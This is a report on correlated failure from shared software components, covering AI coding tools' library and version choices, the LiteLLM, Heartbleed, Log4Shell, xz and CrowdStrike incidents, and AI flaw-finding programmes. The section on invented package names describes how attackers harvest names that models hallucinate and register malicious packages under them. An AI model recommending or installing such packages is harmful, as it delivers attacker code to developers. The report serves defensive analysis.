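Public dependency maps don't cover private code. Companies keep their own programs, and often their own packages, in private registries, and Ogenrwot and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold there. A map of Maven Central can show which public packages use a library, but not the cheque scanner that a bank's developers built on those packages. It is just as hard for outsiders to tell which components are in vendors' products. They know that AutoCAD and Revit shared a flawed component because Autodesk published a notice about it.

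Dependencies are even harder to measure in industrial equipment. In the construction study, only 15 of the 70 projects for robots and automated machinery (21%) had a dependency file that the scanner could read, compared with 68% of the project-management programs. Robotics developers often use C and C++ build tools that the scanner didn't support. A low count of known flaws in this kind of software may therefore only mean that the scanner couldn't check most of it.

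All these gaps make the maps understate sharing, but the maps can also overstate danger, because a program may never call a component on its list. To check whether a program calls the flawed code, a researcher has to know which function contains the flaw. Heddes, in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, notes that this information doesn't exist for all published flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues did this check for ten flaws in bundled Python libraries, but nobody could repeat it for every flaw on record.

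### From packages to sectors

Package registries record which packages depend on other packages, but not which organisations, such as hospitals or banks, use them. Most claims that different sectors share a component therefore rest on the inference that organisations running a lot of software probably have any component that is common.

Two organisations that each run many programs may well share a library that few programs contain. Suppose the unpacking library is in 1% of business programs, and the hospital and the bank each run 100 programs. If chance alone decides which programs contain the library, each organisation has a 63% chance of running at least one of them, and the chance that both do is 40%. If the library is in 5% of programs, the chance that both have it is about 99%.

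The overlap between two sectors also depends on their vendors. Hospitals tend to buy from a few specialised vendors. If the leading vendor uses the library, most hospitals have it, and if none of the vendors do, perhaps hardly any hospital has it. The same is true of banks. The overlap between two sectors could therefore be almost complete or close to nothing, and we can't work out which from the average for all business software.

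An organisation can also have the library without being exposed, since the bank's copy, for example, might be in a program that only prints address labels. In the model of 100 organisations, q is the chance that an attack succeeds at any one of them, and it can be no higher than the share that run the component. Registry data cannot show how far below that share q lies.

Most direct evidence that different sectors use the same component comes after someone has found a serious flaw in it, when vendors and government agencies work out who is running the product. This happened with the operating system VxWorks. If nobody has yet found a serious flaw in a component, there is usually no list of who runs it.

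## Experiments on which components AI coding tools choose

AI coding tools now pick many of the components in new software. If they keep picking the same few, more organisations will run the same code, and the existing concentration in package registries will grow. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that coding agents, AI tools that carry out whole programming tasks, were already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects. Most people also use the same few agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) puts the combined share of Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot at more than 80%.

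### Established libraries

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave 525 Python tasks to eight language models from 2023 and 2024. They told the models to use an external library but didn't suggest which, and each model answered every task three times. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

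Requiring models to import a library may well have led them to import NumPy needlessly, but their preferences were similar when Twist and colleagues relaxed that instruction. Twist and colleagues also seem to count a task if any one of its 24 answers used NumPy, so 63% overstates how often a single answer would use it. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries. This is weak evidence that the models choose narrowly, because the reference solutions used only 34, although Twist and colleagues stress the contrast with the thousands of popular libraries.

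They also asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for five kinds of project. Nearly every database project used SQLAlchemy. Flask, an established library for web servers, appeared in 88% of the web-server answers, and FastAPI, a newer alternative that was gaining users faster, appeared in 9%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked FastAPI more often than Flask, so defaults can differ between models.

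AI tools increase concentration in a popular library only if they choose it more often than developers would have. Suppose half of developers would have picked Flask. If AI tools make half of the choices and pick Flask 88% of the time, its share rises from 50% to 69%. If developers would have picked it 88% of the time anyway, its share doesn't change. Twist and colleagues did not ask developers to start the same projects, so their results can't show how large the rise would be.

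AI may also influence developers who choose components themselves. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that assistants succeed more often with mainstream languages and frameworks, which gives developers a reason to choose them.

### Agents at work on real projects

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) covers 26,760 code changes that five agents proposed to 1,832 popular GitHub projects. Only 1.3% of the changes added a dependency. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, and Twist and Zhang contrast this variety with the narrow preferences in the earlier experiment.

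Much of this variety probably comes from the projects themselves. An agent that repairs a program built on an obscure library will import that library, regardless of what it would have picked for a new program. A few libraries can also account for much of the use even when the full list is long. React appeared in 36% of the JavaScript and TypeScript changes that imported any external library, and the testing tool pytest in 42% of the Python ones.

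Agents therefore probably have little effect on concentration in established projects. They matter more in new ones, where nobody has chosen the components yet. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, tested this by running Anthropic's agent Claude Code, with the model Fable 5, on four starter projects. The 810 prompts were requests such as "add caching" and never named a product. Amplifying sells similar tests to software vendors, so it has an interest in showing that agents' choices matter.

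Fable chose GitHub Actions, which tests and publishes code automatically, in all 55 of its picks for that job, and Stripe in all 21 for payments. Both are online services, so an outage at Stripe would spread to shops by contagion even if the shops' own code had no flaw. Fable's choices varied more for components that developers build into their products. It picked the database library Drizzle 13 times out of 14 in one type of project, but in 13 of the 20 categories the most common choice depended on the type of project. Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, chose the same tool as Fable for 80% of the prompts given to both.

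### The same version

Flaws usually affect particular versions of a library, so two organisations that both use it may not share a flaw. AI tools could remove some of that protection by choosing the same version for many users. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks and told them to write a version number beside each import. For Requests, a library that fetches web pages, 75% of the answers gave version 2.31.0, although there are more than 50 versions. The models also favoured old releases. Depending on the model, the median version was released 9 to 31 months before the training data ended.

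Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of tasks included at least one library version with a known flaw. Wang and colleagues used only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, which raises the figure, and they did not test whether an attacker could reach the flaws. The most frequent flawed version, Django 6.0.1, is probably an artefact of their method, because they filled in the latest release wherever a model gave no version.

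When the models had to write a separate file of dependencies, as developers normally do, they gave versions for only 6% to 59% of libraries. If no version is given, the installation tool normally fetches the newest compatible release, so the convergence on old versions should be weaker in practice. Telling the models to choose safe versions barely helped, but supplying external version limits greatly reduced the number of known flaws.

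### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can collect these names by asking models for code, then register a malicious package under one of them. A developer who later installs that package on an AI tool's recommendation gets the attacker's code. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.

Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem on 16 models from 2023 and 2024, using 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the test on five newer models in April 2026, checked the names against the live registries in November, and found rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. The best model in the older study already had a rate of 3.6%, so most of the improvement came from open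 models catching up.

Correlated failure depends more on how much the models' mistakes overlap than on how often they occur. All five models, from four companies, invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of competing AI products. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, which often refer to a package by an informal name, or that they overapplied the same naming conventions.

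Each shared name is rare, though, appearing on average 26 times in 199,840 answers, or about once in 7,700. Even if every developer followed the advice, a million similar requests would lead to roughly 130 installations per name. Attackers have also been slow to exploit these names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had a registered package within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. This is a small danger compared with a flaw in a library that a quarter of npm depends on.

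Churilov did not test agents that look up a package before installing it. A lookup stops an agent from trying to install a package that doesn't exist, but it gives false reassurance once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names they flagged already belonged to low-quality lookalikes on PyPI.

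### Code written afresh

An AI tool can also write a function itself instead of importing one, so Fritz and colleagues expected AI-assisted coding to lower the risk from shared dependencies. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) found in February that custom code was the most common answer across 2,430 prompts. Amplifying's later test suggests that newer models write custom code even more often. The table shows the percentage of picks that were custom code across all 20 categories, and separately for caching (keeping recent results ready for reuse) and feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off).

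| Model | All categories | Caching | Feature flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 0% | 66% |
| Opus 4.5 | 11.8% | 27% | 64% |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 33% | 78% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20.5% | 46% | 75% |
| Fable 5 | 21.4% | 57% | 71% |

All five models come from Anthropic, so the trend may not hold for other companies' models. Writing custom code may also only postpone some of the imports. In about a third of its custom builds, Fable named an existing product that could replace its code later.

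Ding and Stevens (2026), in *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, used AI to write 44 modules that need only Python itself, most of them replacements for popular Python libraries. The modules eliminated 88 transitive dependencies. People guided the work and checked the modules against the originals, so the experiment is evidence of what is possible, not of what agents do unprompted. The modules also still rely on the most widely shared code. The PNG module unpacks data with zlib, and the faster version of the encryption module calls OpenSSL. A bank that adopted all 44 would have fewer packages to track but would still share zlib, OpenSSL and the Python runtime with everyone else.

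The new code that AI tools write may also repeat the same mistakes. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models write hundreds of web applications and searched them with two automatic scanners. They measured how often the same flaws reappeared when a model built the same feature, such as a login page, in different applications. Average recurrence ranged from 31% for Grok to 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. The patterns were partly specific to each model, since a record of one model's flaws predicted about a quarter fewer of another model's flaws than of its own. A manual check confirmed that 74% to 82% of the scanners' findings were insecure code, though not necessarily flaws an attacker could use.

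*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) compared scripts from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and found 9 of 17 types of flaw in code from all three. This is much weaker evidence, because there were only nine scripts and the AI reviewer was told to list at most five flaws in each. It listed 45 in total, so it evidently reached the limit every time, which may make the products look more alike than they are.

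Suppose agents write separate unpacking code for the hospital's vendor, the bank and the tax office, and all three versions fail to check the size of an image. An attacker with AI could probably adapt one attack to all three with little effort. The defenders are worse off than with a shared library, because no CVE number covers all three versions, no inventory lists them as related, and no volunteers can publish one fix for all of them.

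Nobody seems to have measured how similar such copies are in real organisations. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) gives some reason to expect similarity. It tested four models on six design decisions, such as how to handle errors, in a project with no earlier example to follow. For five of the decisions, no model ever chose the designated alternative to the usual approach.

### Between a test and a running system

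None of these experiments followed generated code into use at a hospital or bank. Many large organisations restrict developers to approved packages, and human reviewers reject some of the changes that agents propose. In Twist and Zhang's data, projects accepted only 57% of the changes that added a dependency. The experiments can show which components a model chooses by default, but not how many of those choices get past such restrictions and reviews.

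The usual tests of coding agents are little help in studying which components they choose, because they score whether the code works. As *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out, an agent can add a pointless library and still pass. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) proposes a more useful test but has no results so far. The test would record how often agents pick the most popular library for each job, and whether the choice is the same across two agents and two programming languages. Such a test would also need a comparison with human choices, which are getting harder to isolate in public code because researchers cannot detect all the work that agents do.

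### LiteLLM

The spread of AI has also created new shared components, whether people or AI tools choose them. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies through one interface. It has 97 million downloads a month, according to weihaoqu's *litellm Supply Chain Attack*. Many developers never chose it, because it is often installed with DSPy or CrewAI, two frameworks for building AI applications (*LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked*, 2026).

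On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and access keys. *Anatomy of a Supply Chain Attack* recounts how Callum McMahon, at the company FutureSearch, received one of them without asking for LiteLLM. A plugin for the Cursor code editor had pulled it in as a transitive dependency. McMahon's computer ran out of memory, and he traced the problem to the new package. FutureSearch published its own account, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), and updated it through the day as the second malicious version came to light. McMahon also published his conversations with Claude, which helped him confirm that a fresh download contained the malicious file (Willison, 2026). Installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the theft, even if no program used the library.

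HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, by someone who worked on the response, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the same attackers had compromised five days earlier. They used Trivy to steal the token they needed to publish LiteLLM packages. The attack spread from Trivy to LiteLLM by contagion, then hit LiteLLM's users through a common cause.

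Accounts of how long the bad versions were available range from about 45 minutes to three hours. *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, from Shi's AI Notebook, counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The figure is unconfirmed but plausible, since 97 million downloads a month averages about 100,000 every 46 minutes across all versions. The count can include repeated automatic downloads by one company, so it doesn't show how many organisations installed the code or which sectors they belonged to. FutureSearch reported that none of its users were affected. The malicious code was also built to steal credentials, not to stop services, so the case is good evidence of a new shared route into many organisations but not of failures across sectors.

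Projects whose lockfiles pinned an older version of LiteLLM did not download the compromised ones. AI tools tend to specify old versions, which preserves known flaws but would have protected projects that day. The attack was also discovered partly by luck. An engineer noticed a computer misbehaving, as happened with the planted code in xz, and weihaoqu attributes the crashes to a mistake by the attackers, without which the theft might have gone on for days or weeks.

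## Incidents before AI discovery: Heartbleed, Log4Shell, xz and CrowdStrike

The best-documented failures of shared components happened before AI tools could find flaws in them. Heartbleed (in OpenSSL) and Log4Shell (in Log4j) were accidental flaws, the xz backdoor was sabotage, and a faulty update caused the CrowdStrike failure. Researchers know fairly well how widely each component was used, but much less about the harm that followed.

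### Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts connections for websites, email servers and many devices. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a feature called a heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive the word along with whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the site's private encryption key. AI has since found other flaws in OpenSSL.

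The code containing Heartbleed had been in use for two years when Neel Mehta, who worked on security at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. The security firm Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later, on 2 April. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reports that the OpenSSL team decided to publish a fix once it learned that two groups knew of the flaw, and did so on 7 April. Google, CloudFlare and Akamai had already begun protecting their own servers, while Cisco, Juniper and Ubuntu learned of the flaw when the public did.

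Codenomicon suggested that 66% of encrypted websites were vulnerable to Heartbleed, but that figure was the combined market share of Apache and nginx, two web-server programs that use OpenSSL. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the million most popular sites and estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted ones were vulnerable. The upper figure includes all sites that supported heartbeats and ran an affected server program. The lower figure includes only those that also used newer encryption standards, which OpenSSL introduced in the same version as heartbeats. The market-share figure was therefore at least a fifth too high, and perhaps nearly three times the true share.

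The scans also found 74 kinds of vulnerable devices and software packages, including printers, firewalls, security cameras, power monitors, remote-access systems for industrial controllers, and a till system for pizza shops. Many sectors use these products, but the scans didn't identify the products' owners, so they can't show how many hospitals or banks were exposed.

Large sites repaired the flaw quickly. All but five of the top 100 were safe within 22 hours, and all of the top 500 within 48. Among encrypted sites in the top million, 11.5% were still vulnerable after two days and 3.1% after almost two months; most of the improvement came in the first two weeks. Repairs were correlated too. Ten networks, most run by hosting companies, held more than half of the vulnerable web servers on the internet. When a few of these companies patched in late April, the number of vulnerable servers worldwide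 fell by almost half within a day.

Some of the delay occurred because operators did not know their servers were vulnerable. Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues began warning operators whose servers were still vulnerable. They sent the warnings in two waves, using the second group as a comparison until it was warned, and found that a warning raised the rate of patching by 47%.

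Even after a site was patched, an attacker who had already copied its private key could impersonate it until the operator replaced both the key and the certificate that links the key to the site. Within a month, operators had patched 73% of the servers that were vulnerable on 9 April, but only 10% of the vulnerable sites had new certificates. Of those sites, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

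In traffic records from four sites, Durumeric and colleagues found no Heartbleed attacks before the flaw's disclosure. Afterwards they found attempts from almost 700 sources, the first within a day. They could document little harm. Thieves took about $6,500 in bitcoin from 12 customers of one exchange, which repaid them. Two other exchanges suspended transactions until they had patched the flaw.

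In August 2014, Community Health Systems, which ran about 200 US hospitals, disclosed a much larger theft, in which intruders copied personal data on 4.5 million patients. The security firm TrustedSec reported that the intruders got in by using Heartbleed to steal passwords from a network device. TrustedSec relied on an unnamed person close to the investigation, so the link is plausible but not well established. Heartbleed attacks normally left no trace in a server's own logs, so other victims may never have learned how their data was stolen.

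### Log4Shell

Log4j records events in Java programs, such as failed logins. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a contributed feature that let it look up information on other computers while writing a record. No one reported until 2021 that outsiders could trigger this feature. An attacker who typed the right text into a login box could make Log4j fetch a program from the attacker's computer and run it.

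Google (2021) found that just over 17,000 packages on Maven Central, or 4% of the registry, had at least one version that depended on the flawed Log4j code. Its initial count was 35,863 packages, or over 8%, because the CVE record had named two parts of Log4j before a correction made clear that only one was flawed.

Only about 7,000 packages in the original count depended on Log4j directly. For more than 80% of all the packages counted, Log4j was more than one level down, often five levels and sometimes nine. These figures come from the uncorrected count and may be off, but the depth of the dependencies explains why repairs were slow. Java developers usually name an exact version of each dependency, so a fix at the bottom of a chain requires a new release at every level above it. JavaScript developers more often accept a range of versions, so they can get a fix at the next build.

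Within a week, maintainers had fixed 13% of the packages in the original count. Google called this a rapid response, and by past standards it was. By the time of the count, maintainers had fixed only 48% of the Java packages affected by earlier critical flaws, regardless of how many years they had had to fix them.

An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. Log4j's maintainers work in public, so anyone could read their proposed fixes from 29 November and download a trial version from 6 December. On 9 December a Chinese security firm posted a picture of a working attack. The US Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the trial version, but could not verify this (*Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*, 2022). The official fix came out on 10 December. Researchers then found more flaws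 in Log4j, and organisations had to install three more versions before the end of the month to stay up to date.

One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j flaw on its own networks, about a year's work for 18 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that such efforts delayed other work, including the repair of other flaws. The model of 100 organisations leaves out this form of correlation. When every organisation needs the same few specialists in the same week, each becomes easier to attack through flaws unrelated to Log4j.

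Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw, though observers had trouble telling attackers from researchers scanning for vulnerable systems. Criminals used Log4Shell to install ransomware and mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers. But in July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and it found less exploitation than many experts had predicted.

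This doesn't show that there were few attacks, because the Board found no authoritative data on exploitation in any industry. Many organisations don't record whether an intruder used Log4j, and reporting is largely voluntary. The review lasted 90 days and did not reach some sectors, such as medical devices. The Board also expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer.

If harm really was low, the reason matters for what AI may change. The enormous repair effort may have worked, in which case organisations could hope to repeat the success with the next flaw, provided they have time. Or attackers may have struggled because each product passes text to Log4j in its own way, so they had to adapt the attack to each one. AI could remove that protection by making the adaptation easier. The evidence does not settle which explanation is right, and both may be true.

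### xz

The compression library xz is a real counterpart to our unpacking library. One person had maintained it since 2009, and nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the xz attack from the project's code history, emails and GitHub records. A new contributor appeared in October 2021 and spent more than two years doing useful work, most of it on documentation and translations. In 2022 other accounts, probably fake, complained on the mailing list that the project needed more maintainers. By the end of that year the new contributor was publishing releases and had become the project's default contact. Only eight of the contributor's changes were malicious, all of them in 2024, and the first version with the planted code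 came out on 24 February.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who develops the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor about five weeks later. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing that remote logins used too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. Debian reverted to an older version of xz the day it learned of the problem. Red Hat (2024) found affected versions in a test release of its free Fedora system but none in its commercial system. Nobody is known to have used the backdoor, and the main burden was reviewing almost three years of changes.

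It is less certain how close the xz backdoor came to wide release. In *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, Schneier thought it was a few weeks from reaching Debian and Red Hat systems, which run on most of the internet's servers. Przymus and Durieux also conclude that the attacker timed the release for new versions of both. But the versions they name, Red Hat 9.4 and Debian 12.6, were updates to existing systems, and such updates normally keep the library versions the system started with. The backdoor might have taken much longer to reach most servers, though it probably would have eventually.

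The count of 30,000 packages is also a poor measure of exposure, because the backdoor worked only through OpenSSH, a remote-login program, on certain Linux systems. Linux distributors had modified OpenSSH in a way that made it depend on xz, so a map of the unmodified program's dependencies would have missed the connection.

A planted flaw lets the attacker choose when to strike. Anyone who finds an accidental flaw can use it or report it, so an attacker who saves one for later may lose it, as Heartbleed's two discoveries in twelve days suggest. Once the flaw is public, attackers also have to act before organisations patch it. By contrast, Schneier explains that the xz backdoor worked only for someone with a particular secret key. No fix would have existed until somebody noticed the backdoor, so whoever planted it could have waited until most Linux servers had it, then attacked them all in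 one night on a holiday weekend. In the model, q would have been close to the share of organisations with the affected setup, because none of them would have patched.

Waiting to use the xz backdoor would have given engineers more time to notice something odd, but each use might have left traces. A spy would therefore probably have used it sparingly, against a few valuable targets. A mass attack would have suited someone who wanted disruption and was willing to use the backdoor only once.

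Attackers can sometimes choose when to exploit an accidental flaw too. In May 2023 the criminal group Cl0p exploited an unpublished flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, over a US holiday weekend. The attacks compromised more than 2,700 organisations in health, finance, government and other sectors. But until that weekend, Cl0p risked a researcher reporting the flaw first.

AI may also make sabotage easier. Przymus and Durieux point out that language models could produce the kind of routine contributions that earned the xz attacker trust. One person could then build a reputation in dozens of small projects at once, but would still need the maintainers to hand over control.

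### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs so deep inside Windows that an error in it can crash the whole computer. In 2024, CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 business customers, including almost 60% of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) (Fortune, 2024).

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file, and customers had no way to delay files of this kind. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, much faster than anyone repaired the other three components. But many of the machines that had already loaded the file could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was large because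 so many of the affected machines belonged to organisations that provide critical services.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of the losses, $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies excluding Microsoft. Claims Journal (2024) breaks this down by sector. Press reports disagree about the share of health companies and banks that were affected. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) gives roughly 75%, while CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company* gives about 67%. The share for manufacturing in the table is calculated from the sector's total loss and its average loss of $6 million per affected company.

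| Fortune 500 sector | Estimated direct loss | Companies disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $1,938 million | 67–75% |
| Banking | $1,149 million | 67–75% |
| Airlines | $860 million | 100% (6 of 6) |
| Manufacturing | $36 million | about 5% (6 of 130) |
| All sectors | $5,400 million | 25% (124 of 499) |

Health and banking bore 57% of the loss but earn only 20% of the revenue. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, estimated these figures with a model rather than taking them from the companies' accounts. The total leaves out smaller companies, other countries and the knock-on losses of firms that depended on the ones that failed, so the worldwide cost must have been higher. Parametrix also warns insurers against using this event as their main guide to cloud service failures.

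*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) provides rare direct evidence from one sector. The researchers were already scanning the internet addresses of US hospitals to detect ransomware attacks, and on 19 July they saw disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. The connections hospital groups use to exchange patient records failed 128 times that day, compared with about six on a normal day. Of 1,098 disrupted services, 239 were directly involved in patient care, such as displaying scans or monitoring babies before birth. Of the disruptions found by scanning addresses, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than 48.

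The study covers only hospitals that use Epic's records software. Tully and colleagues counted a hospital as disrupted if its responses to an address scan fell well outside their usual range. This can happen on an ordinary day, so 34% may be somewhat too high. They also could not see whether staff worked around the problem, and they did not measure harm to patients. A scan also cannot separate common-cause failures, in which a hospital's own machines crashed, from contagion through a supplier.

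Organisations that used different software largely escaped disruption. Airlines and banks in China, which has tried to replace foreign software with its own, operated normally. Technology companies mostly run their services on Linux. Of the more than 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix monitors, about 700 reported an interruption that day, compared with about 300 on a normal working day and more than 1,000 during some earlier outages at other providers.

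### Exposure and harm compared

The time in use runs from the first release of the flawed code to its discovery.

| Incident | Time in use | Measured reach | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 2 years | 24–55% of popular encrypted sites | Data thefts, the largest only loosely linked |
| Log4Shell | 8 years | 4% of Java packages | Ransomware, and very high repair costs |
| xz | 5 weeks | Mainly test versions of Linux | None known |
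| CrowdStrike | Under 2 hours | 8.5 million machines | Services stopped in many sectors |

The CrowdStrike outage came closest to a fully correlated failure because the company's servers automatically sent the same faulty update to millions of machines within 78 minutes. An attacker trying to do the same damage through Heartbleed or Log4Shell would have had to find each victim, get past its defences and then do something harmful, while the victims were patching. Those flaws exposed far more organisations, but the harm was uneven and much of it is hard to trace.

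Even CrowdStrike's failure was only partly correlated. If 60% of the Fortune 500 were customers and 25% had disruptions, about four in ten customers were affected. Under the earlier formula, the correlation between any two customers' failures would be roughly 0.4. The unaffected customers may have used Falcon on few Windows machines, or had those machines switched off at the time.

But the formula treats organisations as independent once the fault is live, and the airlines show that this can be badly wrong. If each of the 499 companies had independently had a 25% chance of disruption, all six airlines would have been disrupted together in only about one in 4,000 such events. Airlines evidently buy similar software and use it in similar ways. Correlation can therefore be moderate across the whole economy but nearly complete within a single sector, and it is the correlation among airlines that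 matters to passengers.

The airlines failed at the same time but recovered at different speeds. Delta cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days, affecting 1.3 million passengers, while its main competitors were soon back to normal. A shared component may determine which organisations fail initially, but how long each failure lasts also depends on the organisation's own systems and staff.

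The timings also give a rough idea of how long organisations should wait before installing an update. A customer able to delay CrowdStrike's file by two hours would have avoided the outage, and the same delay would have prevented many of the LiteLLM downloads. It would not have helped with xz, which went unnoticed for five weeks. Waiting also leaves systems exposed to known flaws, and one company saw a surge of scanning for Log4Shell within two hours of the flaw's publication. A delay of a few hours still looks worthwhile for routine updates, but not for urgent fixes to internet-facing systems.

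### The bias in famous cases

People remember these four incidents because they were unusually large or frightening. Google found that the average published flaw in Java packages affects 2% of Maven Central, while the median flaw affects less than 0.1%. Log4Shell affected 4%, more than 40 times the median. Anyone who treats it as typical will badly overestimate the danger from the thousands of other flaws.

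The choice of cases can also make accidental flaws look less harmful than they are. WannaCry exploited such a flaw, disrupted hospitals and factories, and caused losses that some estimates put as high as $4 billion. A comparison that used WannaCry and MOVEit instead of Heartbleed and Log4Shell would suggest that flaws regularly do serious harm in many sectors at once. Because WannaCry spread by itself, it also came much closer to the speed of a bad update.

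Other cases are missing from lists of incidents because nobody noticed them. A better-made xz backdoor would not have slowed down logins, and it would not be on any list. The known cases of sabotage are therefore probably the clumsier ones, and counting them is a poor way to estimate how many attempts have succeeded.

For the same reason, counting famous incidents can't give us s, the yearly chance that a shared component develops a usable flaw. The list includes only components that had already failed or nearly failed, so four incidents in about ten years don't imply a rate of 40% a year. A fair estimate would start with a list of widely used components drawn up in advance and count all the years in which nothing happened to them.

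## How fast AI finds flaws in shared code, and how fast they are fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, describes a search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects that underpin much of the internet. Anthropic chose the projects before looking for flaws, which avoids the bias of relying on famous cases. Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not yet released to the public, flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity.

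Human reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 by then. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but agreed with the serious rating for only 1,094. Maintainers disagree with the model about severity even more often. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared flaws that both had rated: the model called 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers did so for 51.3%. Even if half of the serious ratings are wrong, code that many organisations share contained thousands of serious flaws.

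About 50 partner organisations also searched their own software with the same model, and in the first month found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model considered serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. The models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

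Other companies run similar programmes. IBM (2026) announced in October that Lightwell, which it runs with Red Hat, had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Java library vulnerabilities* that the companies named no libraries and gave no CVE numbers, severity ratings or time frame, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the flaws were as serious as Log4Shell or all were minor. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a programme that covers everything from listing an organisation's software to proving that a repair works, with $1 billion in credits for defenders. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* that in June OpenAI added Patch the Planet, an initiative for open-source projects.

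These programmes can't measure what share of AI-found flaws lies in shared components, because the companies chose to search in shared components. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the guide to a free scanning service, lists the number of users and dependent projects among the factors the company considers when accepting a project. IBM describes all of its 400 flaws as being in widely used libraries.

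### Where the queue forms

Finding a flaw protects users only after someone confirms that it is real, the maintainers write and release a fix, vendors build the new version into their products, and users install it. Anthropic publishes a dashboard that covers the first part of this process. A message on Openwall (2026), a site for security mailing lists, quotes some of the dashboard's first figures, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives several of the latest.

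| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The biggest drop comes at the checking stage. Reviewers had checked only 17% of the possible flaws by November, and Anthropic calls human validation its bottleneck. But adding reviewers would mostly lengthen the queue at the next stage. Between late August and early November, reviewers checked 1,368 more possible flaws, while the number patched rose by only 208.

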